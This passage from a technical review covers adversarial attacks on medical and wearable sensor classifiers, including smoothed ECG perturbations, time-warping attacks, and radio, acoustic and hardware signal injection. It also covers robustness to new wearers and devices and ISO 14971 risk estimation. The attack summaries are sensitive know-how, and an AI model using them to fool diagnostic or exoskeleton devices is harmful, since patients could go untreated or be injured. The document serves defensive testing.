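Here θ is a sequence the same length as the recording, and θ∗K replaces each value of θ with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours. Han and colleagues used five such averages, spanning 5 to 19 samples. At 300 samples a second, a common rate for ECGs, the widest covers 63 milliseconds. PGD adjusts θ instead of the signal and keeps each value of θ between −ε and ε. Averaging can't move values outside that range, so the smoothed perturbation also stays within it.

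In a one-step version, the tester calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, sets each value of θ to ε or −ε to match the gradient's sign, and smooths the result. If the gradient changes sign at every sample, an unweighted five-sample average leaves only a fifth of the perturbation and about a fifth of the damage. If the gradient keeps the same sign for long stretches, smoothing barely weakens the attack. Comparing the plain and smooth curves therefore shows how much of the damage comes from jitter between samples.

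The smooth attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the recordings it had classified correctly. For recordings with atrial fibrillation, the aim was to make the network answer "normal", which could leave a patient untreated and at higher risk of a stroke. Two doctors compared 250 altered recordings with the originals and judged, on average, that 98.6% still showed the same type of rhythm. Shown a pair, they picked out the altered recording 95% of the time with ordinary PGD but only 62% of the time with the smooth attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

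Han and colleagues also made 1,000 versions of one altered recording, each time adding a little Gaussian noise and smoothing the signal again. All of them fooled the network, so the harmful signals fill a region around that recording rather than a single point. But each version started from a successful attack, so the result doesn't show that adding random noise to a clean recording would fool the network.

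### Shifts in time

When someone takes a slightly quicker step, the peaks in the signal arrive a few samples early. Comparing the two steps sample by sample makes them look very different, although the movement is almost the same. Dynamic time warping is a distance measure that first finds the best way to match the samples of two signals, x and z. It fills in a table from the first pair of samples to the last:

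C(i, j) = d(xᵢ, zⱼ) + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}

The difference between two samples is d, and the last entry in the table is the warping distance. For the signals 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, the sample-by-sample differences add up to 2, but the warping distance is 0 because warping aligns the peaks.

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, argue that a perturbation within ordinary distance limits can change a recording's true class. In one activity dataset, some recordings of different activities were within a distance of 2 of each other. FGSM and PGD needed a budget of at least 2 to fool the classifier on more than 70% of recordings. If the distance and the budget are on the same scale, an attack of that size could turn a recording of one activity into a genuine example of another, and the classifier's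 new answer would be correct.

Their attack works as follows:

1. Choose a random way of matching the samples, avoiding extreme ones that match a few samples of one signal to very many of the other.
2. Use gradient descent to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer, with a penalty for distance from the original under that matching.
3. Add a reward for moving away from the original sample by sample, so that the search covers perturbations that FGSM and PGD would miss.

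Keeping the matching fixed avoids a slow recalculation at every step. The distance under any one matching is at least as large as the warping distance, so an upper limit on it also limits the warping distance.

With full access to the classifier, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer for every input on the five main datasets, which included atrial fibrillation and epilepsy recordings. It also fooled most of the other classifiers, including ones trained on FGSM or PGD examples. The published algorithm penalises distance but doesn't enforce a fixed limit on it, which makes the 100% success rate less impressive.

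Time warping also doesn't rule out jitter. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that, for the same numerical limit, it allows every perturbation that the squared sample-by-sample distance allows, as well as others. A tester who wants realistic signals should therefore combine it with a smoothness constraint.

For some devices, changing the timing of a signal changes the correct answer. Doctors recognise atrial fibrillation partly by the irregular gaps between heartbeats, so stretching some gaps and shrinking others could create a real sign of the disease. A network that estimates gait phase should change its estimate when a stride is delayed. Time warping suits activity recognition better, since the correct label is still "walking" when someone walks slightly faster.

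### Neighbouring electrodes and single sensors

FGSM can raise the reading at one scalp electrode and lower it at the next, but a real disturbance usually reaches neighbouring electrodes together because electrical activity spreads across the scalp. *Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) modelled this spread and also designed perturbations to look natural. The attacks still succeeded more than 50% of the time against EEGNet.

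The simplest way to add such a constraint is to assume a single source, s(t), that reaches electrode c with strength a_c between 0 and 1. The perturbation at that electrode is then a_c·s(t). A one-step attack chooses the source as

s(t) = ε·sign(a₁g₁(t) + a₂g₂(t) + … + a_C g_C(t))

where g_c(t) is the gradient for electrode c at time t. If two neighbouring electrodes have equal and opposite gradients, ordinary FGSM exploits both, but a source that reaches them equally has no effect.

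An attacker may control only one of several sensors. Setting the perturbation budget to zero on the other channels, as described earlier, limits what the attack can change. However, the attack still uses the complete window to compute its gradient, including data from sensors that a real attacker might not see.

Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022), in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, tested this harder case on MHealth, the 12-activity dataset of body-worn sensor readings from Sah and Ghasemzadeh's transfer study. The target network took input from chest, wrist and ankle sensors, but the attacker could see and alter only the ankle sensor's readings. A second network learned to turn the ankle readings up to that point into a perturbation that would make the target output an activity the attacker had chosen. Once trained, this second network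 did not need the other sensors' readings or future samples.

When the attacker had real recordings from all three sensors for training, more than half the attacks succeeded even for the hardest pair of activities, making jogging look like running. Attacks succeeded less often when the attacker had to guess the other sensors' readings with a model trained on data from five or three other people. Making arm-raising look like walking still usually worked, because the target model relied heavily on the ankle sensor to recognise walking, but most attempts to make arm-raising look like jogging failed.

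The ankle sensor was probably a good one for the attacker to control. A network that used only the ankle sensor recognised at least 88% of the examples of every activity, while one that used only the chest sensor recognised 48% of standing examples and 54% of sitting examples. An attacker who controlled the chest sensor might therefore do much less damage. The study also tested the attack on only two people.

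*A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used the same dataset to attack each of eight groups of channels separately. In 96.46% of attacks, the model predicted the activity the attacker had chosen. Accelerometers were the most vulnerable, at 99.83%. Magnetometers were the least vulnerable of the motion sensors, at 91% to 95.5%. Because only 28% to 42% of attacks transferred from one sensor to another, the paper suggests redundant sensors as a defence.

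Those success rates should be reported with the perturbation size. The paper reports an 8% improvement over PGD, but its method had a budget of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for PGD, so the larger budget could explain the improvement. If the data were standardised, a budget of 0.6 would allow a change of 1.5 m/s² on the earlier example accelerometer, more than seven times the typical offset that Bosch Sensortec lists. The paper is also inconsistent about which sensors are most vulnerable, since its introduction says that ECG channels are more vulnerable than multi-axis motion sensors.

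Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata suggest checking for inconsistencies between sensors as a defence. For example, readings that show the ankle walking while the chest is perfectly still should raise suspicion. An attacker who knows about this check could design perturbations that pass it, so a fair test of the defence has to include such attacks.

### Ways to reach the signal

According to *Recent Advances in Wearable Sensing Technologies*, attackers can target the wearable, the data in transit or the remote service that analyses it. Each route gives the attacker a different amount of control, so the test should match the route.

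| Route | What the attacker can change | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app or cloud service | Any value, possibly after filtering | FGSM and PGD on the model's input |
| Wireless link | Readings as the device sends them | One fixed change per reading, with no knowledge of later ones |
| One compromised sensor | That sensor's channels | A zero budget for all other channels |
| Sound or radio interference | Whatever the electronics pick up | A perturbation added before the filter that works without exact timing |
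| The body | The pulse or movement itself | Recordings of people under the altered conditions |

The insulin attack described earlier used the wireless link and kept its false glucose readings within what is possible for a human body. *Continuous Authentication against Collusion Attacks* describes how an attacker can feed false motion data into an Android phone or use a robotic arm to produce real motion.

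An attacker who can reach the signal still needs a workable perturbation. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out that standard attacks need a new perturbation for every recording and every channel. These attacks also need the whole recording to calculate the perturbation, and a live device may already have acted by then. A perturbation that works on many recordings, whatever its timing, would avoid both problems.

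*Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* built such perturbations for ECGs and tested them on hardware. It optimised each short waveform to work on average across many heartbeats, shifting it randomly in time because an attacker can't hit an exact point in the beat. In simulation, one waveform made 65.4% of beats look like early beats from the upper part of the heart, and another made 56.2% look like early beats from the lower chambers.

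The researchers then wired a signal generator into the path between a volunteer's electrodes and the classifier. They tested two waveforms in ten two-minute runs each, injecting the waveform 40 times per run. The first waveform produced an average of about five extra beats of the intended type per run, and the second about three. The success rate fell from more than half in simulation to around one in ten.

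The second waveform also caused many errors that the attack did not intend. The classifier put about 12 beats per trial in the wrong category without an attack, but with the waveform it put about 45 in a category that was neither normal nor the intended one. The waveform was large, so it may have acted mainly as noise. Injecting a random waveform of the same size would have tested this, but the only control had no injection.

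The paper concludes that hospital staff are the most plausible attackers, because they could have access to both the device and the classifier's details. It acknowledges that a specialist looking at the trace would probably notice something wrong.

### Radio interference with a muscle-sensing armband

Radio interference, unlike a wired connection, doesn't require access to the device. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks*, by Hongyi Xie, describes hardware tests on a consumer armband that recognises seven hand gestures from muscle signals. The attack assumes full knowledge of the network. Xie averaged the gradient over time so that the attack wouldn't have to be synchronised with the muscles, and over the armband's eight channels because a radio signal tends to affect them all. The table compares signals sent at the same power from one metre away.

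| Radio signal | Accuracy | Chosen wrong gesture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | – |
| Random noise | 75.2% | 1.1% |
| Fixed imitation of a fist | 71.2% | 5.4% |
| Perturbation made for the network | 58.3% | 25.2% |

Random radio noise accounts for more than half of the 39.5-point fall in accuracy, so much of the problem is ordinary interference. Designing the signal for the network lowered accuracy by another 17 points and made the attacker much better able to choose which wrong gesture the network reported. Accuracy under the designed attack rose with distance, from 86.4% at three metres to 93.8% at five.

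These results need replication. The paper says that a "victim" performed the gestures but also that they came from an existing dataset, so it isn't clear whether anyone wore the armband during the attack. It reports p = 0.152 for the fall from 97.8% to 75.2%, which is hard to believe when each result has a standard deviation below two points. The stated perturbation size is also inconsistent, because an SNR of 10 to 20 dB corresponds to 10% to 32% of the signal's amplitude, while the paper gives 1% to 10%. The discussion lists accuracy under attack as 39.5%, which is apparently the size of the drop.

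If the hardware results are correct, interference can disrupt this type of armband at close range. They are weak evidence about a prosthetic hand with better shielding. Xie did not test the defences the paper proposes.

### Physical attacks on motion sensors

The 2026 review by Kurniawan and colleagues found a large gap between digital and physical evidence. In the studies it covers, digital attacks succeeded 85% to 98% of the time. Hardware tests had success rates of 70% to 97%, but only for systems that sense movement from Wi-Fi or radar signals. The review calls physical attacks on wearable motion sensors "entirely unvalidated".

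That claim is too sweeping if it refers to the sensors themselves. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues used sound to make accelerometers report false movement. They tested 20 models from five manufacturers, according to *Physical Noninvasive Attacks on Photoplethysmogram by Computer Controlled Blood Pressure Cuff*. Fortune (2017) reported that they also made a Fitbit count thousands of steps that nobody had taken. The review's literature search began in 2019, so it would have missed this work.

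More recent work has extended sound attacks to other devices. In *Siren Song*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disturbed the motion sensors in a commercial mixed-reality headset, also a wearable, and made virtual objects move or jump. *Banshee* (2026) did something similar to the gyroscopes that stabilise drone cameras.

But a false step count is much easier to produce than a precisely shaped perturbation. Huang and colleagues explain that sound can in principle add a constant error to a sensor's readings, but fine control is difficult in practice because the sensor sits inside the headset and the attacker doesn't know the exact timing. An FGSM perturbation would be even harder to produce because it consists of hundreds of separate increases and decreases. None of these experiments used sound to deliver a perturbation calculated from an activity-recognition network, so the review's finding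 still holds in that narrower sense.

A constant offset is therefore a better model of an acoustic attack than FGSM's jitter. To find the worst offset, the tester sums the gradients over time for each channel and shifts the whole channel by ε in the direction of the sum's sign. The same test covers a badly calibrated sensor.

Headset and drone studies also show the value of comparing sensors. When Huang and colleagues simulated a large error in the motion readings, the readings no longer matched the camera images, and the tracking software lost its position and reset. *Banshee* proposes using such a mismatch to detect an attack, then limiting how fast the camera can turn. An exoskeleton could similarly reduce its torque when its angle sensor and gyroscopes give conflicting readings.

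Attackers can also change what the sensor measures without tampering with the electronics. *GaitSpoofNet* describes a study in which a treadmill helped impostors copy the strides of 18 phone users to fool a system that identifies people by their walk. The blood-pressure cuff study applied the same idea to an optical pulse sensor by interfering with blood flow in the arm. The sensor correctly measures the altered pulse, so checking it for faults won't reveal the attack.

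### What digital tests still reveal

A good argument for digital tests is that a decision is fragile if a tiny change reverses it, whether or not anyone could cause that change in practice. If a change smaller than the sensor's normal error turns "seizure" into "no seizure", the developer should want to know what the network is relying on.

Fragility under FGSM is weaker evidence of how often the device will fail, since a fragile network can still work well for years. The Han study makes this fragility more concerning for ECGs because its perturbations remained harmful after smoothing and most were hard for doctors to spot, although an algorithm had to search for them.

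The most informative approach is to add the constraints one at a time and record the smallest ε that changes the decision. Suppose a fall detector fails at ε = 0.02 under ordinary PGD, at 0.03 when the perturbation must be smooth, and at 0.5 when it can affect only one sensor. The failure then doesn't depend mainly on jitter, and a single faulty or hacked sensor is unlikely to hide a fall. An attack route that can alter data from all the sensors at once, such as the phone app, deserves more attention.

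A constrained attack can also fail because the constraint makes the search harder, so it needs the same checks as any other attack. Comparing it with the unconstrained attack is another check. Ordinary PGD searches all perturbations within ε, including smooth ones, so if the smooth attack does more damage at the same ε, ordinary PGD hasn't found the worst case.

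## What the tests show about new people, devices and settings

FGSM and the noise sweep both add perturbations to an existing recording. A new patient, a new device or a badly placed strap often changes the recording far more than either test does, and in patterns that neither test creates.

| Change | Example | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| New person | A taller wearer with a longer stride | The timing, size and shape of every movement differ |
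| Impaired gait | A foot that drags after a stroke | Parts of the stride shorten, lengthen or disappear |
| Moved or rotated sensor | A strap that slips or twists | Channels mix, or measure a different part of the limb |
| New hardware | A different sensor chip or filter | Scale, noise and frequency content differ |
| Another day | A tired wearer who has put the strap on again | Several changes happen together |
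| Unfamiliar activity | Stairs, for a model trained on level walking | The training data contain nothing similar |

In *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 229 papers and treated most of these changes as separate tests. They considered the hardest test to be training on one dataset and testing on another, because people, sensors and procedures can all differ at once. They cited a study in which such combined changes lowered accuracy by 42.4%.

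### A sensor rotated by 20 degrees

Suppose a chest sensor has one accelerometer axis pointing up and another pointing forward. When the wearer stands upright, the vertical axis reads 9.8 m/s² because of gravity and the forward axis reads 0. If the strap tilts the sensor by an angle θ, each axis picks up part of the other's signal:

forward′ = forward × cos θ + vertical × sin θ

vertical′ = vertical × cos θ − forward × sin θ

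At a tilt of 20 degrees, the forward axis reads 3.4 m/s² and the vertical axis 9.2 m/s². With the standard deviation of 2.5 m/s² from earlier examples, every sample in the forward channel shifts by 1.34 standardised units. This is more than 13 times an ε of 0.1 and exceeds the example grid's highest strength of 1.

Suppose the software reports bending whenever the forward channel averages more than 0.7 over a window of 100 samples. For an upright wearer the average is 0, and FGSM can raise it by at most ε, so the attack can't cause a false report until ε exceeds 0.7. That is almost nine times the budget that matched the accelerometer's listed offset. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 typically moves the average by only 0.1, because most of it cancels. Although the software does very well on both tests, tilting the sensor by 20 degrees makes it report bending in every upright window.

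Running FGSM at ε = 1.34 wouldn't show which models tolerate rotation. That budget lets the attack change most of the signal, so nearly every model would fail. For example, a model that uses only the total acceleration, √(x² + y² + z²), gives the same output at any angle, but FGSM can still cause errors in it.

A better test is to rotate the recorded signals in software in several directions, by 5, 10, 20 and 30 degrees for example, and plot the results as another robustness curve. A strap that slides 20 degrees around the shank hardly changes the effect of gravity, but it shifts about a third of the leg's swing into a different gyroscope channel. Software rotation can't reproduce a sensor that slips to another part of the leg, because that part moves differently.

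### Another device and another day

In *Trust in Human Activity Recognition Deep Learning Models*, Simons (2021) measured how changing the device or the recording session affects a network's accuracy. Simons was the only participant because of pandemic restrictions, and wore two commercial devices with accelerometers while walking, sitting, standing and lying down. Simons trained the network to recognize these four activities from one device's recordings of the first session. The table gives its average accuracy over 50 training runs.

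| Test recordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same device, same session | 99.6% |
| Same device, different session | 51.0% |
| Different device, same session | 41.3% |
| Different device and session | 19.3% |

Guessing would give about 25%. The two devices recorded the same movements at the same time, so differences in movement can't explain the 58-point loss on the second device. The devices were worn in different places, one on the lower right abdomen and the other on the upper left, so the hardware may not explain the loss either.

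The training runs also varied much more on the second device, even though they had performed similarly on familiar recordings. The standard deviation across runs rose from 1.8 points to 13.7.

Simons also trained a network on both sessions and added walking up and down stairs. The network scored 99.1% on the device it was trained on and 65.7% on the other. A network trained on the second device lost more accuracy, falling from 95.4% on that device to 29.6% on the first. Testing in only one direction would have given a poor idea of the loss in the other.

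A result from one participant doesn't show how large such losses usually are, and some systems lose very little. In *Human Activity Recognition from Smartphone Sensor Data for Clinical Trials* (2025), accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.4% wherever people carried the phone, and was lowest when they held it in the hand. *RETRACE* (2026) estimates drug craving in people with opioid use disorder. When its developers trained on data from the left wrist and tested on data from the right, one version's score fell from 0.721 to 0.679 and another's rose from 0.704 to 0.714. The second version relied less on heart-rate features, which may depend more on how the sensor sits.

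### Stroke survivors in a knee exoskeleton

In Ryu and Hur's September 2026 study, five stroke survivors wore a powered knee exoskeleton, and the networks used data from a single motion sensor on the thigh. The table gives the typical error in gait phase, as a percentage of the stride, for networks first trained on healthy walkers.

| Network | No adaptation | After one short walk | With continued updates |
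|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 22.2% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 14.6% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Transformer | 7.4% | 3.5% | 2.9% |

A model that always gave the same phase would have an error of about 29%, and the unadapted LSTM was not much better than that. The transformer, which can compare all parts of the window directly, did far better, with an error of 7.4%. But the average stride here lasted 1.45 seconds, so that error still corresponds to about 107 milliseconds. In the earlier torque example, a delay of 60 milliseconds was enough to keep the motor pushing as the foot left the ground.

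Most of the improvement came from a small amount of the wearer's own data, collected on a first walk with only four to seven usable strides while a pressure sensor under the heel supplied the correct phase. The results don't isolate the effect of stroke, because the patients also wore a different sensor from the healthy walkers and had a motor attached to the leg.

The motor's assistance can also differ between calibration and use. For one participant, Ryu and Hur calibrated the transformer during a walk without assistance. Its error was then 3.2% without assistance, but 6.4% and 4.6% under two kinds of assistance, even with continued updates. The higher error could also reflect fatigue or the passage of time, since the conditions came one after another.

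Ryu and Hur also tried to correct for differences in sensor orientation. They found the direction of gravity while each person stood still and the main axis of rotation while the person walked, then rotated the signals to match the training data. Before any adaptation, this cut the convolutional network's error by 37% and the transformer's by 23%, but increased the LSTM's by 12%. Aligning the axes is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network will make smaller errors on a new person's data.

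All of these results come from recordings made in a single session, and the networks' estimates never controlled the motor. The participants were all men with ischaemic stroke who could walk without a cane. Errors could be larger in people with more severe impairments, and taking the device off and putting it back on the next day could undo some of the calibration.

### Joint moments on three devices

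A developer can give a network inputs that mean the same thing on every device, rather than adapting the network to each one. Hwang, Park and colleagues tried this in *A Unified Kinematic Representation Enables Reusable Biological Joint Moment Estimation* (October 2026). Their software converts each device's readings into joint angles and angular velocities, from which a network estimates the joint moment. They trained the networks only on public laboratory data from 51 people.

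Eight healthy adults then tested the method with a hip exoskeleton, a knee exoskeleton and a set of body-worn motion sensors. None of the training data came from these three devices.

| Device | Typical error, Nm/kg | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Hip exoskeleton | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Knee exoskeleton | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Motion sensors on both legs | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Hwang and colleagues cite errors of 0.15 Nm/kg at the hip and 0.13 Nm/kg at the knee from an earlier exoskeleton study by Molinaro and colleagues, who trained their model on labelled data from their own device. The new method came close to this at the hip but was clearly worse at the knee, although the two studies used different people and activities. The hip controller applies 12% of the estimated moment, so an error of 0.17 Nm/kg would change the motor torque by about 1.6 Nm for someone weighing 80 kg.

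The error at the hip was 0.12 Nm/kg when people walked at 0.8 metres per second and 0.25 Nm/kg at 1.6 metres per second. Averaging across speeds hides this difference, and testing at only one comfortable speed would not have shown it.

The results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the conversion to joint angles helped, because the study didn't compare the network with one that reads raw signals. The same laboratory also built both exoskeletons, and the participants only walked on level ground and ramps. The conversion can also introduce errors. If a strap slips by 20 degrees after calibration, software that calculates the knee angle from sensors on the thigh and shank could be wrong by up to 20 degrees. A motor encoder, which measures the angle at the hinge, would avoid that error.

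### Do the two tests predict real losses?

Recruiting new patients takes much longer than running a noise sweep, so a sweep that could predict how a model performs on new patients would be useful. Mohammadi and Zarei left out a test on another hospital's recordings, arguing that simulated changes are a more thorough way to examine differences between hospitals than a single comparison between real hospitals.

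The researchers are right that simulation has advantages. Another hospital may differ in its patients, electrodes and filters all at once, while a simulation can change only the filter and repeat the test at several strengths. But their conclusion requires evidence that a detector's performance drops as much in the simulation as it does on real recordings from elsewhere. They had prepared four public EEG collections in a common format but demonstrated the detector on only one. Running it on the others would have tested their argument directly.

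Researchers made this comparison for image recognition in 2020. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers on artificially altered images and on new, unaltered ones. They realised that comparing accuracy on the new images would mostly reward models that were better to begin with. They therefore defined effective robustness as

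accuracy on new data − accuracy expected from the model's clean score

The expected accuracy comes from a trend fitted to 78 ordinary models. In the paper's illustration, one model falls from 80% to 75% on new data and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new data, although it loses 14 percentage points and the first loses 5. Whether either is unusually robust depends on how ordinary models with the same clean accuracy perform on the new data.

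Taori and colleagues then looked at models with special training or extra data. Effective robustness on a newly collected version of the standard test set had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped, but it didn't always work.

Models trained to resist attacks did better than expected on small changes between neighbouring video frames, by 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points on two datasets. However, this training usually lowered their accuracy on clean images so much that ordinary models still did better on the altered frames. In wearables, this training might help with slight differences between strides but not with a 20-degree rotation of the device.

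The choice of artificial test also matters. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that carefully selected sets of corruptions predicted natural robustness better than existing benchmarks did. The image evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that a generic noise sweep predicts performance on new patients, but not a reason to abandon simulation. Rotations, changes in signal strength and slightly stretched strides seem more promising than more levels of white noise.

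In a small comparison on wearable data, Simons added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to one device's test windows and fitted a curve relating accuracy to the distance between the noisy and original windows. Simons then measured the distance between that device's recordings and a second device's simultaneous recordings. The curve gave a predicted accuracy of 81.6% at that distance, but the actual accuracy was 65.7%.

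According to the fitted curve, noise would have needed about 1.8 times as much power to do that much damage. Simons aligned the two recordings in time by eye, which probably makes the failure look smaller than it was, because any misalignment would normally increase the measured distance and lower the predicted accuracy. But the test covered only one person, one model and one pair of devices, so it can't establish whether noise sweeps rank models correctly.

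Direct tests of that question on wearable or physiological signals from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. *SOTER* (2026), which presents a foundation model for wearable signals, includes both a noise sweep and forecasts on datasets outside the training data. Its model had the lowest error at all six noise levels on three datasets, and under the heaviest noise it still matched or beat the other models' results on clean data. The model may simply have been a better forecaster from the start, so the comparison has to control for performance on clean data to separate robustness from general quality.

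### A study that could settle the question

The study would need many models, both the FGSM and Gaussian noise tests, and several real changes, such as new people and devices. *HAROOD* (2025) would be a good starting point because it provides six activity datasets and tests for new people, body positions, devices and times. It also includes 16 training methods, each with two kinds of network, for a total of 32 combinations. No method was best on every test, so the models' rankings change between tests. Researchers could add models trained on noise or attacks, because they would learn very little from comparing models with almost identical robustness.

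For each model, they would measure:

1. Accuracy on clean recordings that match the training conditions but played no part in training.
2. Average accuracy over a fixed grid of noise strengths, and separately over a grid of FGSM strengths. PGD and the other checks described earlier should come first, or a model with masked gradients could finish at the top.
3. Accuracy after each real change, with everything else kept the same where possible.

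They would then rank the models on each measure and calculate a partial rank correlation. If N is the noise score, S is accuracy after the real shift and C is clean accuracy, it is

r(N,S given C) = [r(N,S) − r(N,C) × r(S,C)] / √[(1 − r(N,C)²)(1 − r(S,C)²)]

Suppose noise scores and real-shift scores have a rank correlation of 0.70, and their correlations with clean accuracy are 0.80 and 0.85. The partial correlation between them, controlling for clean accuracy, is only 0.06. The noise sweep would then add almost nothing to clean accuracy as a predictor of real-shift scores.

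With 32 models, a partial correlation near zero has a margin of error of almost 0.4, so the study could miss a useful relationship. With 200 models, the margin would be about 0.14. Retraining one design many times doesn't provide the same variety as testing different designs. More models also can't make up for too few test participants, so the uncertainty calculation should resample people as well as models.

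Researchers should report results separately for each kind of real change, such as a new person, device or setting. Noise scores might predict results on a new device but not on a new person. In that case, a manufacturer could use the noise sweep to screen hardware changes but would still need to test the model on new volunteers. Researchers should also test whether rotations and other realistic simulations predict these results better than noise does. If they use some datasets to choose the best simulations, they need to confirm the choice on others.

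Among ordinary image models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on the newly collected test set almost perfectly. Platte and colleagues found almost no such link for new people in their phone-sensor study, so researchers can't assume that wearables will show a linear relationship, or any relationship at all.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

If a model can't handle every change, the device could at least recognise some of them and stop. Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025) built an exoskeleton that does this in *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*. They trained seven networks to estimate gait phase from recordings of nine people walking and jogging on a treadmill. The networks' estimates usually differ more on unfamiliar movements than on familiar ones, so the controller stops the motors from assisting when the variance of the estimates rises above a threshold.

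The researchers tested the system on recordings first, then on three new users who walked, jogged, jumped, sat down and climbed stairs on an outdoor course. They scored it with the J-statistic, which adds the percentages of familiar and unfamiliar movement that the system classifies correctly and subtracts 100. J fell from 92.3 on the recordings to 74.4 outdoors, where the F1 score was 89.3%.

The reported recall is almost certainly the share of familiar movement that the system recognised, although the paper defines it as the share of unfamiliar movement. Recall stayed at exactly 90.1% when Tourk and colleagues left out the stairs, which counted as unfamiliar and caused many of the errors. It should have changed if it measured unfamiliar movement. If this reading is right, the exoskeleton withheld assistance during about 10% of familiar movement and kept assisting during about 16% of unfamiliar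 movement.

Tourk and colleagues set the threshold to cover 99.5% of the training data, so it should have rejected only 0.5% of familiar windows. Outdoors, the system rejected almost 8% because of a distribution shift, even when the moments around changes of activity were excluded. This matters to users, who trust an exoskeleton less when it unexpectedly fails to assist on 2% to 5% of steps, according to evidence the paper cites.

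Many of the unwanted pushes came on the outdoor stairs, where the system was right only 71.1% of the time, compared with 88.9% on a standard staircase. The outdoor steps were unusually low and deep, so climbing them resembled walking up a ramp. Mistaking shallow stairs for a ramp may do little harm, because similar assistance could still help.

Stopping also takes time, because smoothing the warning score adds a delay of about a quarter of a second and each one-second window still contains some of the previous movement. The smoothing delay is about a fifth of a 1.2-second stride, which is long enough for the device to give the wearer a mistimed push.

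Disagreement between networks can't reveal errors that they all share. If seven copies of the bending detector all average the forward channel, a tilted sensor will make all seven give the same wrong answer, with no warning. Tourk and colleagues also tried a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, hoping it would reconstruct unfamiliar movements badly. The method failed on standing and sitting, probably because such simple signals are easy to reconstruct even when the network has never seen them.

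Simons found Gaussian noise more useful for detecting a change of device or session than for predicting accuracy. Simons trained a small network to distinguish clean walking data from the same data with noise at 8 dB. The network was then 97.6% accurate at distinguishing the original recordings from those made on another device or in another session, although all the recordings were of one person walking.

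A detector like this flags changes in the input, but a change doesn't necessarily mean the model will be wrong. The detector might reject data from a new sensor that the model could handle well. It could also flag every step a stroke survivor takes as unfamiliar, and the exoskeleton would then never assist them.

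## What the results can support in a medical safety claim

A medical safety claim is about how likely the device is to injure someone and how serious the injury would be. Estimating either from a robustness curve requires several more numbers that neither FGSM nor a noise sweep can provide.

### From a wrong output to an injury

Manufacturers usually argue safety using ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The manufacturer identifies each hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and traces the events that could lead to a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to that hazard. The probability of harm is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, multiplied by the probability that it then leads to harm.

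Suppose the hazard is a glucose sensor that reads 10 mg/dL too high, and the harm is a seizure or loss of consciousness at night. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads 10 mg/dL too high all night | 1 in 50 nights | Measurements of sensors in use |
| The wearer's glucose falls too low | 1 in 10 | Patient records |
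| The forecast stays above the alarm level | 1 in 5 | Robustness test |
| Nobody wakes up or notices | 3 in 10 | Studies of users |
| The low glucose causes a seizure or loss of consciousness | 1 in 100 | Clinical data |

The first four steps lead to the hazardous situation, in which someone is asleep with low glucose and no alarm has sounded. Its probability is 0.00012 per night. Including the last step lowers the probability to 0.0000012, or about one injury in 830,000 nights. At that rate, 100,000 users would suffer about 44 injuries a year. ISO 14971 doesn't specify an acceptable number, so the manufacturer has to set a limit and justify it.

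The robustness test supplies only the third number, and it has to match the sensor error. This error is constant, so the tester should raise every reading by 10 mg/dL. FGSM, limited to the same 10 mg/dL change per reading, moved the prediction of the straight-line forecaster described earlier three times as far, so it would overstate the risk.

Halving any of the five probabilities halves the risk, so retraining the network isn't necessarily the best remedy. A finger-prick test each evening might catch most badly calibrated sensors and prevent more injuries than retraining would.

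With noise, the manufacturer also needs to know how often each strength occurs. For a seizure detector, the overall chance of a miss is

P(miss) = Σ P(noise strength s during a seizure) × (miss rate at strength s)

The share of seizures a detector misses depends on both its robustness curve and how often seizures happen at each noise level. Suppose it misses 8% of seizures in light noise, 10% in moderate noise and 40% in heavy noise. If 95% of a patient's seizures happen in light noise, 4% in moderate and 1% in heavy, it misses 8.4% overall. For a patient with a loose strap, the shares might be 70%, 20% and 10%, and the same detector would miss 11.6%. Measuring noise during ordinary wear could give the wrong shares, because a convulsion shakes the sensor. The calculation also only works if the noise in the sweep resembles the real disturbance, which white noise often doesn't.

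The severity of harm from a wrong output depends on how the device uses that output and on who is wearing the device. An exoskeleton that applies a fifth of the estimated moment does less harm than one that applies all of it, and a cap on insulin doses limits the damage from a bad forecast. The same mistimed push could be a nuisance to one wearer and cause another to fall.

Rare situations also become more likely to occur over years of use. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS for Long term usage* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of someone with an automated insulin system who exercises hard straight after a meal. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so the usual dose for that meal can cause dangerously low glucose. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on any given day has a 31% chance of happening at least once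 in ten years. If the test recordings contain no such event, adding noise to them won't show how the system would respond to it.

### Why security needs a separate assessment

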